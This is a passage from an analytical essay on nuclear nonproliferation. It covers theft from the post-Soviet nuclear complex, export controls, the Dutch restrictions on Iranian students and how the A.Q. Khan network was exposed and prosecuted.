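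MPC&A added machinery but kept some of the old emphasis on people. The National Academies committee listed staff screening and the two-person rule among the parts of a modern system, along with fences and detectors. Americans wanted Russia to depend less on its workers' loyalty, but nobody proposed that it stop checking whether they were loyal.

### Paying the scientists

The Soviet nuclear complex could lose expertise as well as fissile material. The American government tended to cite a figure of 60,000 experts whose skills could help another country's weapons programme. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States and its allies worried that poverty would lead some of these experts to sell their skills to Iran or North Korea.

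In response, the International Science and Technology Center paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, and two American programmes tried to create civilian jobs for them and bring businesses to the closed cities. These measures targeted particular people because of what they knew, so they count as watching people in the broad sense, although the consequence for the person was a research grant.

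In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About 20% would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, which still counted as a "rogue" state at the time. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to consider it, but Russian grants made no such difference.

Western sponsors may have chosen scientists who were already successful and therefore less tempted to leave. The result for Russian grants makes this explanation less likely, because success at home should then have had a similar effect. But scientists with Western friends and sympathies may have been more likely to apply for Western money, so selection remains a possible explanation. The survey also measured only what scientists said they would consider, and saying they might work in Syria doesn't mean they would have gone.

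Documented sales of expertise were rare. Schweitzer (2000) wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons specialists had sold secrets by then, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Twenty years after the Soviet collapse, the US-Korea Institute's study reached much the same conclusion about nuclear experts. It found far more confirmed cases of technicians and guards trying to sell material or let outsiders in.

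Scientists could also pass on knowledge without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) noted that concern had increasingly shifted to foreigners who came to study in the former Soviet republics. In July 1998 Russia closed a training programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. Grants to weapons scientists in cities such as Sarov did not address this risk.

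Critics complained that the grants produced nothing lasting. According to the US-Korea Institute, the programmes were very good at giving scientists temporary research contracts but much less successful at finding them permanent jobs outside weapons work. Russia's own attempts to convert its weapons plants had also done badly. Bukharin and colleagues blame a lack of investment, business skill and market knowledge, among other things, and the 1998 crisis added to the difficulties.

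The criticism is fair if the aim was to shrink the weapons complex permanently. But successive temporary contracts may have been enough if the aim was to get several thousand knowledgeable people through a bad decade without a tempting offer from abroad. The low number of known sales is consistent with that, but would also be expected if most scientists never wanted to go.

### Later cases and the thefts nobody found

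There were more smuggling cases after the quiet years. In April 2000 Georgian police arrested four people at Batumi, on the Black Sea, with 920 g of 30% enriched uranium. Radiation detectors at the border may have detected the uranium first, and police may then have followed the suspects to the city. If so, it is one of the few cases in which watching material and watching people clearly worked together. A month later Russian authorities detained a man at Elektrostal, near Moscow, who was trying to sell 3.7 kg of 21% enriched uranium. An official thought the uranium might have left its plant in the mid-1990s.

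The Harvard project that published Bronner's account of nuclear smuggling called for more cooperation between police and intelligence services, including sting operations. The record of the 1990s supports that recommendation. A thief who has left the plant must find a buyer, and it is hard to find one without talking to other people.

But police and security services have reasons to claim success. In December 1998 the Russian security service announced that it had stopped a group of workers from stealing 18.5 kg of nuclear material in the Chelyabinsk region, which would have been by far the largest theft on record. The announcement came two days before an annual holiday honouring the secret services, and some Russian researchers suspected that the regional office had invented the plot to impress Moscow. An energy ministry official later confirmed the plot, and some American analysts took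 it seriously, but nobody has reported a trial.

International figures have the opposite problem, because the IAEA's trafficking database contains only what governments choose to report and the agency cannot investigate on its own. The database omitted the thefts at Luch, Andreyeva Guba and Sevmorput, as well as the loss at Sukhumi. Its cases for 1993 to 2001 add up to 8.73 kg of HEU and plutonium, while a Stanford University database gives more than 40 kg. Potter and Sokova's list reaches a similar total only if it includes the 18.5 kg from Chelyabinsk, which never left the plant.

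The IAEA counted 168 incidents in 31 states in 2023, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Wrap up*. That number covers many kinds of radioactive material, so it is a poor guide to how much plutonium or HEU is on the market.

Thefts that nobody discovered are missing from every database, and they probably differ from the ones that were discovered. Suppose, for illustration, that amateurs commit 20 thefts and police discover 80% of them, while professionals with a buyer waiting commit 5 and police discover 10%. The police would then expect to find 16 amateur thefts and perhaps one professional theft, or none. They might conclude that nuclear thieves are almost always incompetent. Yet about half of the eight or nine thefts they missed would be by professionals, who would have delivered the material to their buyers.

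The few accounting discoveries in the table are therefore stronger evidence than the many arrests. Accounting failed to expose thefts that certainly happened, such as Smirnov's. The arrests show that police caught some thieves, but not what proportion of thieves they caught.

It is still unclear what happened to the uranium from Sukhumi. An official of the institute said in 2001 that only 655 g was involved and that it had turned up in Poland. A year later he said that the 655 g had been his own laboratory's stock, and that the whole institute might have had 2 kg or more. Neither Georgia nor Poland has acknowledged recovering the uranium.

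## Export controls on goods, knowledge and named people

The Soviet thieves were trying to sell material that already existed. A government that wants to produce its own needs equipment, and it usually has to buy some of it abroad. Export controls exist to stop such purchases. As the controls spread from reactors to ordinary industrial goods and then to knowledge, officials had to look harder each time at who was buying or learning. This makes the controls a weaker fit for the chokepoint claim than they first appear, even though a customs officer can open a crate without knowing anything about the person who ordered it.

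### How a licence works

The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 member governments, which agree on common rules for nuclear trade. The group keeps two lists (Reitmann 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). One covers nuclear material and equipment made specially for nuclear use, such as reactor parts and gas centrifuges. The other covers dual-use goods, including certain valves, pumps and lasers. The rules are not legally binding. Each government writes them into its own law and issues its own licences, and the group does not check whether governments do so properly.

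Most conditions on nuclear equipment exports apply to the buyer's government. It must promise not to use the equipment for nuclear explosives and must protect it against theft. A country without nuclear weapons must also have IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. An official can check all this without knowing the names of the plant's engineers.

Dual-use goods need more judgment. Suppose a company receives a foreign order for radiation shielding windows, which have peaceful uses in work with radioactive material but could also go into a weapons laboratory. The exporter checks the product against the list, which covers only advanced versions so that ordinary trade can continue. If the windows are on the list, the exporter applies to its government for a licence. Before approving the sale, officials should get a statement from the customer of how and where the windows will be used, and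 an assurance that they will not be used for a nuclear explosive or for nuclear work outside IAEA safeguards.

Officials then have to decide whether to believe the customer. The group's dual-use guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), list nine factors for them to consider. Six concern the customer's country or the risk in the planned use, such as whether the country belongs to the NPT and whether the goods are for an enrichment plant. The other three concern the customer. The first is whether the stated use makes sense for this buyer. A shielding window, for example, is a more plausible purchase for a hospital than for a furniture importer. The second is whether the buyer has made secret or illegal purchases before, and the third is whether a government has already refused it a licence or it has diverted an earlier purchase.

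Member governments tell each other when they refuse an export, partly through a secure online portal. An official who gets an application for the same item and customer is supposed to consult the government that refused. Otherwise, as Reitmann points out, a buyer could "shop around" until a government agreed.

### What India and Iraq changed

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States. Seven major suppliers began meeting in London the following year. By 1978 they had agreed on a list of nuclear goods that they would export only under IAEA safeguards and other conditions. The slightly older Zangger Committee already had such a list but admitted only NPT members. The new group included France, an important supplier that had not signed the treaty.

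These first controls covered things that few companies make and few customers need. Iraq got around them by buying more ordinary goods. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, one NPT member, plainly Iraq, put much of its effort into acquiring unlisted dual-use items and using them to build the listed ones. In Warsaw in April 1992, the group's 27 members agreed on guidelines and a list for dual-use goods, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 15 July 1992 vol 211 c735W*, 1992).

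Iraq also showed that belonging to the NPT did not prove a government's good faith. So in 1994 the suppliers added the Non-Proliferation Principle, under which a government should approve a sale only if it is satisfied that the goods will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

A decade later the group adopted a "catch-all" rule, under which governments must require a licence for goods on neither list if the goods "are or may be intended" for work on a nuclear explosive. Almost any product could fall under this rule, so officials have to rely on what they know or suspect about the customer. The group's technical experts also discuss taking items off the lists once those items are too widely available to control, which leaves the catch-all rule as the main protection for them.

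In the 1946 plan, an unauthorised uranium mine was a warning sign whatever its owner said it was for. An order for a reactor from a country without safeguards is nearly as clear a sign. An order for a pump is weak evidence, so somebody has to judge the buyer's intentions, and the 1946 board thought inspectors would do that badly. A government needs to know more about the buyers when the ingredient is more common, which is a small real version of Bostrom's argument.

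How firmly the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules hold also depends on its members' politics. Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India in January 2001 despite the objections of 32 of the group's 34 members at the time, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. In 2008, at American urging, the members exempted India from the requirement to have safeguards on all its nuclear material.

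Checking customers works only if governments share what they know, and Reitmann reports that they now share less because relations between several members have worsened. The IAEA has long wanted to see records of refused exports, but the members have not agreed to share them, partly because some worry about commercial secrets. IAEA analysts investigating whether a country has secret nuclear work therefore lack a useful record of what it has tried to buy.

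### Resolution 1540 and the middlemen

A supplier in a country outside the group, or a broker who never handled the goods, could escape the controls entirely. When the A.Q. Khan network became public, the American research institute Carnegie noted that many of its activities had broken no existing law. It wanted nonproliferation rules to apply to individuals and companies as well as governments.

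The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, adopted in April 2004, binds every UN member, including those that never joined the NPT or the suppliers' group. States may not give any support to non-state groups that try to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also have effective export controls, including on goods that only pass through their territory. This duty extends to brokering and to services such as finance and transport (UN Security Council, *2004 United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, 2004). According to Carnegie, states also had to make proliferation by individuals and companies a crime.

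A country with no nuclear industry may still have a busy port or a factory that makes valves suitable for nuclear use. Many such countries now copy the suppliers' lists into their own law, often as part of a ready-made package based on EU rules.

The resolution widened the group of people governments had to watch. Licensing had mostly concerned the seller and the final customer, but the new duties also covered brokers, shippers and banks. It also made the possible penalties more severe, since someone who breaks a criminal law can go to prison, while a customer who fails a licence check loses only the purchase.

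### From drawings to students

The United States tried to control nuclear knowledge long before it tried to control goods such as pumps. After the Baruch Plan failed, its main nonproliferation strategy was to keep information about weapons and nuclear fuel secret, as Pregenzer describes. The Soviet and British tests of the late 1940s and early 1950s showed that secrecy had achieved little, and the United States loosened the rules without abandoning them.

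Under the suppliers' export guidelines, technology directly connected with a listed item should get as much scrutiny as the item itself. Published information and basic scientific research are exempt. A journal article on the physics of enrichment can therefore be sent to any country, but a manufacturer needs permission to export its unpublished drawings for a listed machine.

Drawings can be checked at a border like other goods, but someone who has learned how to use them can carry that knowledge home without any paper, so some governments also control who may learn it. American law treats the release of controlled technical knowledge to a foreign national as an export, which officials call a deemed export, even if it happens in an American laboratory. Britain vets foreign students through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme. Both countries apply these rules to people because they are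 foreign nationals, before anyone has looked at what they have done.

Resolution 1737, which the Security Council adopted against Iran in December 2006, combined these methods. It restricted trade with Iran's nuclear programme and listed individuals by name. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2011), a letter from the Dutch foreign minister to the lower house of parliament, describes a further duty under the resolution to prevent specialised teaching or training of Iranian nationals in subjects that could help Iran's sensitive nuclear work or the development of missiles and other means of delivering a nuclear weapon. This duty covered every Iranian citizen, not only the people the Council had individually listed.

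### The Dutch exclusion of Iranian students

The Netherlands applied the clause literally. From 2008, Iranian nationals needed an exemption from the education minister to take certain specialised courses. Twente University went further and temporarily barred all students from Iran, arguing that it could not keep them out of open lectures, according to DutchNews' *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court* (2012).

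Three people with both Dutch and Iranian nationality (an undergraduate, a graduate student and a professor) went to court over the Dutch rule banning Iranians from certain subjects. The rule applied to them whether or not anyone suspected them of anything. In February 2010 the district court in The Hague ruled that it was discriminatory. *Iranian students face discrimination* (DutchNews, 2010) cites a Dutch television report that no other country had such a ban.

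The government appealed. In July 2010 it also published a revised rule, the *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2010), in the Staatscourant, the official gazette, but this still applied to Iranian nationals. The government lost again in April 2011. By the claimants' account on berthub.eu, the appeal court found that the UN had never called for excluding one population group, that the exclusion did not work, and that the stigma had reduced the claimants' chances of academic jobs. By the same account, the court said that if the state wanted to protect its secrets better, it should take measures that applied to everybody.

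In his letter of July 2011, the foreign minister argued that the distinction by nationality came directly from Resolution 1737. He also said the judgment protected only the people who had sued, so the government would keep applying the rule to other Iranian students.

The resolution's wording gave the minister some support, since it did refer to Iranian nationals, but the Supreme Court ruled against the government in December 2012. It found that a state could comply with the sanctions without treating Iranians differently, and that other countries had done so. A state can, for example, require everyone who wants to study a sensitive subject to get permission, and refuse it where there is a real risk. Some Iranians will then be refused, but not simply because they are Iranian.

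The court had held that Dutch judges could fully review whether national measures that carry out Security Council decisions respect fundamental rights. Marjolein Busstra (2014), of the Dutch foreign ministry, argued in *The Thin Line Between Deference and Indifference* that the court had followed the European courts too easily, without working out its own reasons.

Two months after the judgment, Iranian students still faced extra paperwork for nine master's degrees, according to DutchNews' *‘The Netherlands continues to discriminate against Iranian students’* (2013). The three claimants were demanding an apology for the damage to their careers.

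The government finally changed the rule in November 2013. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2013) dropped the nationality test by extending the permit requirement to everybody. It also limited the requirement to the most advanced subjects. The list for universities had six entries, all at the technical university in Delft. Two concerned its research reactor or reactor physics, and four aerospace, including a student project. Bachelor's courses were exempt. The minister had to grant permission unless he saw an unacceptable risk that the knowledge would help Iran's programme.

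The government revised the rule again in March 2026:

| Period | Who needed permission | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2013 | Iranian nationals | Certain specialised courses |
| From November 2013, until the EU suspended the nuclear embargo under the 2015 deal | Everyone | Six specialised subjects at Delft |
| Since March 2026 | Everyone | 14 broad fields |

### The sanctions return

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way to restore the UN sanctions that it lifted. After a formal complaint, the old resolutions would apply again unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted. A complaint was made on 28 August 2025, and the Council had passed no such resolution by 27 September. Under the European interpretation, which Iran disputes, Resolution 1737 and five others then came back into force. The EU acted on that interpretation and restored its own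 sanctions on 29 September.

The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken van 26 februari 2026* (2026) lists the restrictions that had returned. They include a ban on dual-use exports to Iran, as well as travel bans and frozen accounts for named people. Money transfers above a certain amount to private individuals require permission.

The knowledge embargo is back, and it applies much more widely in Dutch universities than it did in 2013. It covers 14 fields, including advanced physics, materials science, computer simulation and electrical, mechanical and chemical engineering. Students and researchers of every nationality need permission to enter these fields, although bachelor's students and people already enrolled are exempt. Universities must tell the ministry about course changes relevant to the rule.

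Officials check whether an applicant has a personal, academic or professional network in Iran. They may also search public sources, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *How do I apply for an exemption from the knowledge embargo?* They also check the application against the Dutch sanctions rules for North Korea, Belarus and the war in Ukraine. They ask applicants to cover the photograph and citizen number on their passport copies, because the ministry recognises that it may learn more than it needs. An official can often guess a person's ethnicity, and perhaps religion or politics, from a name and place of birth. A rejected applicant has six weeks to object.

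Some of these controls were in place before the sanctions returned, because separate restrictions related to Iran's missiles had survived the nuclear deal. By 2023, a desk at the education ministry was screening students and researchers in sensitive fields for links to Iran's ballistic missile programme, and a taskforce looked further into possible risks (Staatscourant, 2023).

The present rule is fairer than the one of 2008. An Iranian physicist with no connection to the weapons programme has a right to a decision on her own case, and a Dutch or Chinese applicant who works with an Iranian missile laboratory no longer escapes notice. But nearly every Iranian student has a personal network in Iran, and few other students do. If officials treat family ties alone as a warning sign, they will in effect still be selecting students by nationality. After losing in court, the government ended the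 discrimination by checking more people. The extra burden was small when the list had only six subjects, but 14 fields cover a good part of a technical university.

### Whether checking a buyer is surveillance

An official who checks the buyer of a pump is hardly spying, because the buyer started the process and can walk away, much as a borrower can when a bank looks into his history before making a loan. Few buyers are refused. Reitmann gives EU figures for 2022, which cover export controls of every kind: 2% of exports fell under the controls and officials refused 0.04%. If all the refused goods were controlled ones, officials refused about one in 50 controlled exports. The suppliers' group maintains that nearly all the refusals under its own guidelines concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. If so, a buyer's country usually mattered more than anything an official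 knew about the buyer.

This defence is convincing for most trade in goods, where the customer is usually a company, an order triggers the check, and the worst result is normally a lost sale. It is weaker when members share their refusals with each other. A shared record that a particular customer tried to buy a particular item is close to a blacklist, and an innocent customer may find it hard to correct because the members keep it confidential. Even so, the record starts with something the customer did.

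The Dutch rule of 2008 applied to people with Iranian nationality, whether they were professors or undergraduates, and even if they were also Dutch citizens. They stood to lose an education or a career, and that loss is much harder to describe as a condition of trade. The rule was also a crude way to find people who might help a weapons programme, since it covered Iranians with no interest in one and missed anyone of another nationality who was willing to pass the knowledge on.

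The Netherlands chose the exclusion, as the Supreme Court found, and was not forced into it by scarcity. Some judgment about people is harder to avoid. After Iraq showed what a government could build from ordinary industrial goods, no list of goods could be sufficient, so exporters and officials had to ask who their customers were.

Those questions help only if applicants answer truthfully. A licensing office sees only the customers who apply, under the names they choose to give. If a middleman invents a respectable customer or ships the goods without applying, the office will learn of it only if a supplier becomes suspicious or somebody talks.

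## The A.Q. Khan network and how it was exposed

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan relied on this kind of middleman. From the 1970s he and his suppliers bought equipment abroad for Pakistan's bomb, and from 1987 they sold the same technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Their main product was the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. A government with enough working centrifuges can make HEU itself, so Khan was selling a way around the scarcity that the chokepoint claim depends on.

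### Khan in the Netherlands

The BBC journalist Gordon Corera told Khan's story in a 2006 Carnegie Council talk, *Shopping for Bombs*. In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German venture that enriched uranium for power stations. His job included translating documents about a new centrifuge. India had defeated Pakistan in 1971, and the Pakistani prime minister, Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto, wanted a bomb. Khan wrote to Bhutto offering to help, and the government told him to go back to Urenco and spy. He took home the designs and knew which company made each part. His supporters say he stole nothing and only learned on the job.

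The Dutch security service suspected Khan and wanted to arrest him. The journalist Douglas Frantz, who wrote *Fallout* with Catherine Collins, said in the Fresh Air interview *The 'Fallout' Of The CIA's Race To Get Khan* (2011) that the Dutch government hesitated because a spy at Urenco was embarrassing, and that the security service asked the CIA to press for an arrest. According to Frantz, the CIA instead told the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could watch him. Corera more cautiously reports a suspicion that Dutch agencies and the CIA had noticed Khan but did not think him worth stopping, at a time when few people believed a developing country could master enrichment.

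By either account, intelligence officers knew about Khan by 1975, before he had built anything for Pakistan, but they underestimated him.

### From buyer to seller

Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975. He and his associates visited Urenco's suppliers at home and paid more than the asking price, which encouraged them to keep quiet. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who specialised in vacuum technology, became one of the main suppliers. By the late 1980s Pakistan could make a bomb.

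The suppliers then looked for other customers. In 1987, in a Dubai hotel room, Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of centrifuge designs. Khan was not there and received less than a quarter of the money, so Corera thinks the European businessmen largely drove the deal. Iran struggled to build centrifuges from the designs and came back for complete machines around 1993. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, had met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. According to the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), Tahir told investigators that he had shipped two containers of used Pakistani centrifuges to Iran in the mid-1990s, for about $3 million in cash that an Iranian brought in two briefcases.

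North Korea apparently got centrifuge technology in exchange for missiles. The evidence is thinner in this case, but Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* says it strongly suggests that the network supplied designs, a few sample machines and lists of suppliers.

Khan also offered his services to Iraq in late 1990. Iraqi officials suspected a sting and asked for a sample first. Albright and Rietz report in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case* that Friedrich Tinner sent goods to Iraq's centrifuge programme the same year, and that Jordan impounded them under the UN embargo that followed the invasion of Kuwait.

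Libya was the network's largest customer. Khan first offered it centrifuges in January 1984, according to the IAEA, but Libyan officials thought the project too demanding for their industry. They received their first complete machines in 1997. After September 2000 they ordered 5,000 of a more advanced model and later raised the order to 10,000. A plant of that size could have made enough highly enriched uranium for roughly ten bombs a year. Each machine has about 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts.

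No single workshop could have made all of these parts without attracting attention. The network divided the work among companies that often did not know what they were making, and shipped the parts to Dubai with false statements about their final use. Workers there repackaged them for Libya. The IAEA names 13 countries whose companies took part. The network also sold Libya a workshop for making its own parts and, in late 2001 or early 2002, documents on how to design and build a bomb. According to Frantz, the documents arrived in a bag from Khan's tailor in Islamabad.

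It is still unclear how much Pakistan's government knew about Khan's deals. Albright and Rietz conclude that he acted without its authority in Iran and Libya, and that in North Korea he went beyond what it had approved. Khan later claimed that he had only followed orders. Corera finds it hard to separate Khan's actions from the state's, since one part of a government may sponsor a deal that another part knows nothing about.

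### Natanz

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran had a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Iran said the site was for studying desertification. IAEA inspectors entered it in February 2003 and found a working group of centrifuges and a hall with room for about 50,000 more. One of the inspectors, Olli Heinonen, asked his escort how Iran had progressed so quickly, and the escort said it had used information from the internet.

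Another inspector, Trevor Edwards, had worked at Urenco in the early 1970s. According to Corera, he saw that the machines matched the Urenco design to the millimetre, and he knew who else had worked there. The centrifuges were physical evidence, but recognising them required someone with Edwards's work experience.

The IAEA's dust samples also pointed towards Pakistan. Iran blamed the traces of enriched uranium found there on contaminated imported parts, which implied that the seller, not Iran, had enriched it. The IAEA then found similar traces on Libya's centrifuge parts. A diplomat told the Taipei Times (2004) that this could support Iran's account, since the Khan network had probably supplied both countries. But Pakistan had not let inspectors take the samples they needed for comparison, so the dust could not yet prove where the parts had come from.

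In September 2003 the IAEA's Board of Governors asked all countries to help it trace Iran's purchases. Albright and Hinderstein read "all countries" as a diplomatic way of saying Pakistan. The inspectors had begun to uncover Khan's dealings with Iran without help from his Libyan customers, but they would not have been at Natanz without the opposition group.

### The Tinner family

American and British intelligence had been investigating the network since the late 1990s. By about 2000 they had a reasonable idea that Khan was selling to Libya.

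One of their sources was Friedrich Tinner's son Urs. *The Low Politics of Nonproliferation*, Mian's review of *Fallout*, summarises the book's account of him. In 1999 Urs was divorced, in debt and working three jobs, including one as a cook, when his father found him work with Khan in Dubai. A CIA officer got talking to him in a bar there. According to Frantz, the officer used Urs's tax problems and a custody dispute as leverage, paid him and promised to protect him. According to *Fallout*, Urs's father and his brother Marco joined the CIA's payroll in December 2002.

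The Tinner family gave the CIA shipping invoices, plans for an enrichment plant and blueprints of two bomb designs. The CIA also used the family to put faulty equipment into the supply chain. Urs Tinner told Collins that he had introduced tiny flaws into centrifuge parts. Other faulty equipment reached Iran. Frantz believes it caused delays until Iranian engineers worked out what was wrong, and that it may have helped Iran in the end.

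### The factory and the ship

The network failed to find enough skilled workers in Dubai, so it moved production of some parts to Malaysia. Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), near Kuala Lumpur, had about 30 permanent staff and made parts for cars and the oil industry. Tahir gave the company an order worth about 13 million ringgit and said the parts were for oil and gas customers in Dubai. Urs Tinner joined as a consultant in April 2002. He took back his drawings when each component was finished and erased the computer copies, and the staff believed his explanation that he was protecting trade secrets.

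SCOPE sent four shipments of parts to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The CIA had penetrated the factory, and American satellites tracked the August shipment as it left Malaysia, according to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*. In Dubai, Tahir put the parts on a German-owned ship, the BBC China. On 4 October 2003 the authorities searched the ship at Taranto, Italy, and removed five containers bound for Libya.

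The parts that the Malaysian police list from those containers total about 25,000. James Lawler, who led the CIA's team against Khan, remembers "hundreds of thousands" in The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan’s nuclear network*. The police list may be incomplete, but it was written much closer to the event.

The search missed centrifuge parts made in Turkey, which were on the same ship and went on to Libya. Tahir told the police that two weeks later he had sent Libya electrical equipment through Dubai, and it also arrived. The Malaysian police thought this suspicious. Albright and Hinderstein's simpler explanation is that the intelligence behind the search was incomplete.

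Urs Tinner left SCOPE the same month with his computer's hard disk and his personnel file. The police took this as an attempt to conceal his activities. Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine*, cited in Arms Control Wonk's *Urs Tinner* (2006), says instead that the CIA had coordinated his departure with the seizure.

### Libya confesses and Pakistan acts

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. Lawler recalls that when American negotiators showed Libyan officials the seized parts, there was silence before one of the Libyans admitted that the programme existed. Corera gives the seizure less credit, saying that Libya decided to disclose the programme for its own reasons and that this was lucky for governments that had argued for years about how to stop Khan. The two accounts are compatible, because a government already considering a deal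 has less room to bargain once the other side has seized its cargo.

IAEA accountancy had not detected Libya's undeclared uranium imports, which began in 1985 and included about two tonnes of a gaseous uranium compound in 2000 and 2001. All the material Libya had declared was present, as in Iraq.

Libya's disclosures exposed suppliers around the world. A text message between two of the network's middlemen in South Africa read, "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all." Albright and Hinderstein suspect that early publicity about the ship gave some members time to destroy evidence. Others talked to the IAEA, and their accounts did not fit Libya's story that it had turned to Khan in 1995. Libya then moved the date of first contact back by about a decade, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.

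Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, was reluctant to act against Khan, whom most Pakistanis considered a national hero. A few months before Libya's announcement, CIA director George Tenet met Musharraf in a New York hotel and showed him plans of Pakistani nuclear equipment that Khan had been selling. In Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025), Lawler calls the evidence "absolutely incontrovertible". Musharraf still left Khan free. In early 2004, US Secretary of State Colin Powell telephoned to warn him that the United States would make the story public within weeks, and Pakistan then detained Khan. Khan confessed on television, received a pardon and went under house arrest.

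| Event | How governments or the IAEA found out | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Khan takes designs from Urenco, by 1975 | Dutch security service | Let him leave |
| Friedrich Tinner sends goods to Iraq, 1990 | Embargo checks in Jordan | Impounded the goods |
| Khan offers Iraq his help, 1990 | IAEA inspectors in Iraq, in the mid-1990s | Little |
| Khan sells to Iran, from 1987 | Western intelligence, by the early 1990s | Little |
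| Libya orders a centrifuge plant, from 2000 | CIA and MI6, partly through informants | Watched, and sabotaged some parts |
| Libya imports undeclared uranium, from 1985 | Libya's own disclosure in 2003 | Inspected, and revised Libya's records |
| Iran builds Natanz | Iranian opposition group, 2002 | IAEA visit, then questions to Pakistan |
| BBC China carries parts to Libya, 2003 | Informant at the factory, and satellites | Seized five containers |

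One of these discoveries came from an export control, an embargo on a whole country. Most of the rest came from informants, defectors' organisations and spies, but several of their discoveries led to no action for years.

### Patience or delay

Tenet credited the seizure to "operational daring". The argument for waiting is that the network had many branches, and arresting one supplier would have warned the others. The CIA also did not know whether there was another customer, perhaps a terrorist group. Corera describes a vigorous debate between American and British officials, who considered blowing up factories in Malaysia. Governments wanted Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda after September 2001, and foreign officials had to be persuaded that this intelligence was worth acting on.

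Collins and Frantz think the CIA was "addicted to information, not action". They say it always wanted more evidence and more time, and that by 2003 the British were urging it to act. Mian explains that they suggest an institutional motive for waiting, which is that the CIA was in charge while this was still a spying operation.

In 2012 Friedrich Tinner told a Swiss court that he had made the first contact with the CIA himself. His family's contract with a CIA front company was dated 18 June 2003. If the Tinners began cooperating only that year, the CIA could not have watched Libya's purchases through them for four years. But a written contract may come long after the first payment, and Albright and Hinderstein agree that American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000.

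Khan's deliveries after that date are a better test. Libya received about two tonnes of uranium compound, the bomb documents and large quantities of centrifuge parts. It said it had not enriched any uranium by the time it gave up its programme and handed over equipment. The bomb documents are the worst loss, because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. Frantz also says that the contents of a workshop in Dubai disappeared overnight and that nobody knows where they went.

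The delay between 2000 and 2003 probably mattered less for Iran, whose last known contact with the network was in 1999. Iran had bought its designs and first machines by then, so the stronger criticism concerns the earlier decades. Western agencies suspected Pakistani help to Iran by the early 1990s and did little about it. Lawler concedes this criticism. He told an interviewer that "we were very slow" because the CIA had not imagined that Khan would start selling. He also blames scarce resources and other Cold War crises. Even at the operation's height, no more than ten people at CIA headquarters worked only on Khan.

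European agencies share the responsibility. Most of the businessmen were European, and the authorities monitored their telephones and order books. One businessman told Corera he knew that every deal he made with Khan was being watched. The agencies treated these men as Pakistan's suppliers and failed to notice that the men had found other customers.

### The CIA and the Swiss prosecution

The Malaysian police report of February 2004 named all three Tinners, and Switzerland began an investigation. American officials, including Condoleezza Rice, who became Secretary of State in 2005, tried to stop it. They wanted to protect the informants and, according to Frantz, six CIA agents who had recruited them and broken into Marco Tinner's home and office. Recruiting Swiss citizens as spies is a crime in Switzerland, but in 2007 the Swiss government decided not to prosecute the CIA's agents.

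The Swiss government also secretly ordered the destruction of most of the evidence against the Tinners. Over two days in February 2008, officials shredded 1.9 tons of paper and drilled through hard drives. The files contained bomb designs that were unsafe to leave in a police store, but also invoices and correspondence that could have identified other members of the network. Mian adds that the CIA kept a copy and, according to the book, had misled the IAEA about the network.

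Investigators rebuilt the case from 39 overlooked files and from copies Switzerland had already shared with other governments. In September 2012 the Tinners pleaded guilty to helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme. Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, are not neutral, because their institute had helped the prosecutors, but they also call the recruitment of the Tinners far more successful than the attempt to protect them afterwards.

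The judges were unimpressed by the Tinners' work for the CIA. They thought the family had cooperated mainly for money and to escape punishment, and they pointed out that the Tinners had known by 1998 or 1999 that they were helping a weapons programme and had told no one. An unnamed European intelligence official, quoted in Inside Story, said Urs Tinner had persuaded his father and brother to keep supplying Khan while they informed on him. Informants inside a smuggling network usually have to keep smuggling to avoid suspicion.

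Nobody has established how much the CIA paid the Tinners. Dawn's *Swiss family used to thwart N supplies, says NYT* cites unnamed officials who put the sum at $10 million, some of it in a suitcase. The judges had evidence that the family received 25.6 million Swiss francs in total, including 22.5 million from Tahir. That leaves at most 3.1 million francs from the CIA and everyone else, unless the family had hidden other accounts, as the judges suspected.

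### Few long sentences

Albright and Rietz estimate that the network had more than 50 key people. Intelligence services watched some of them because of what they sold or whom they worked for. The consequences they faced had little to do with their importance in the network.

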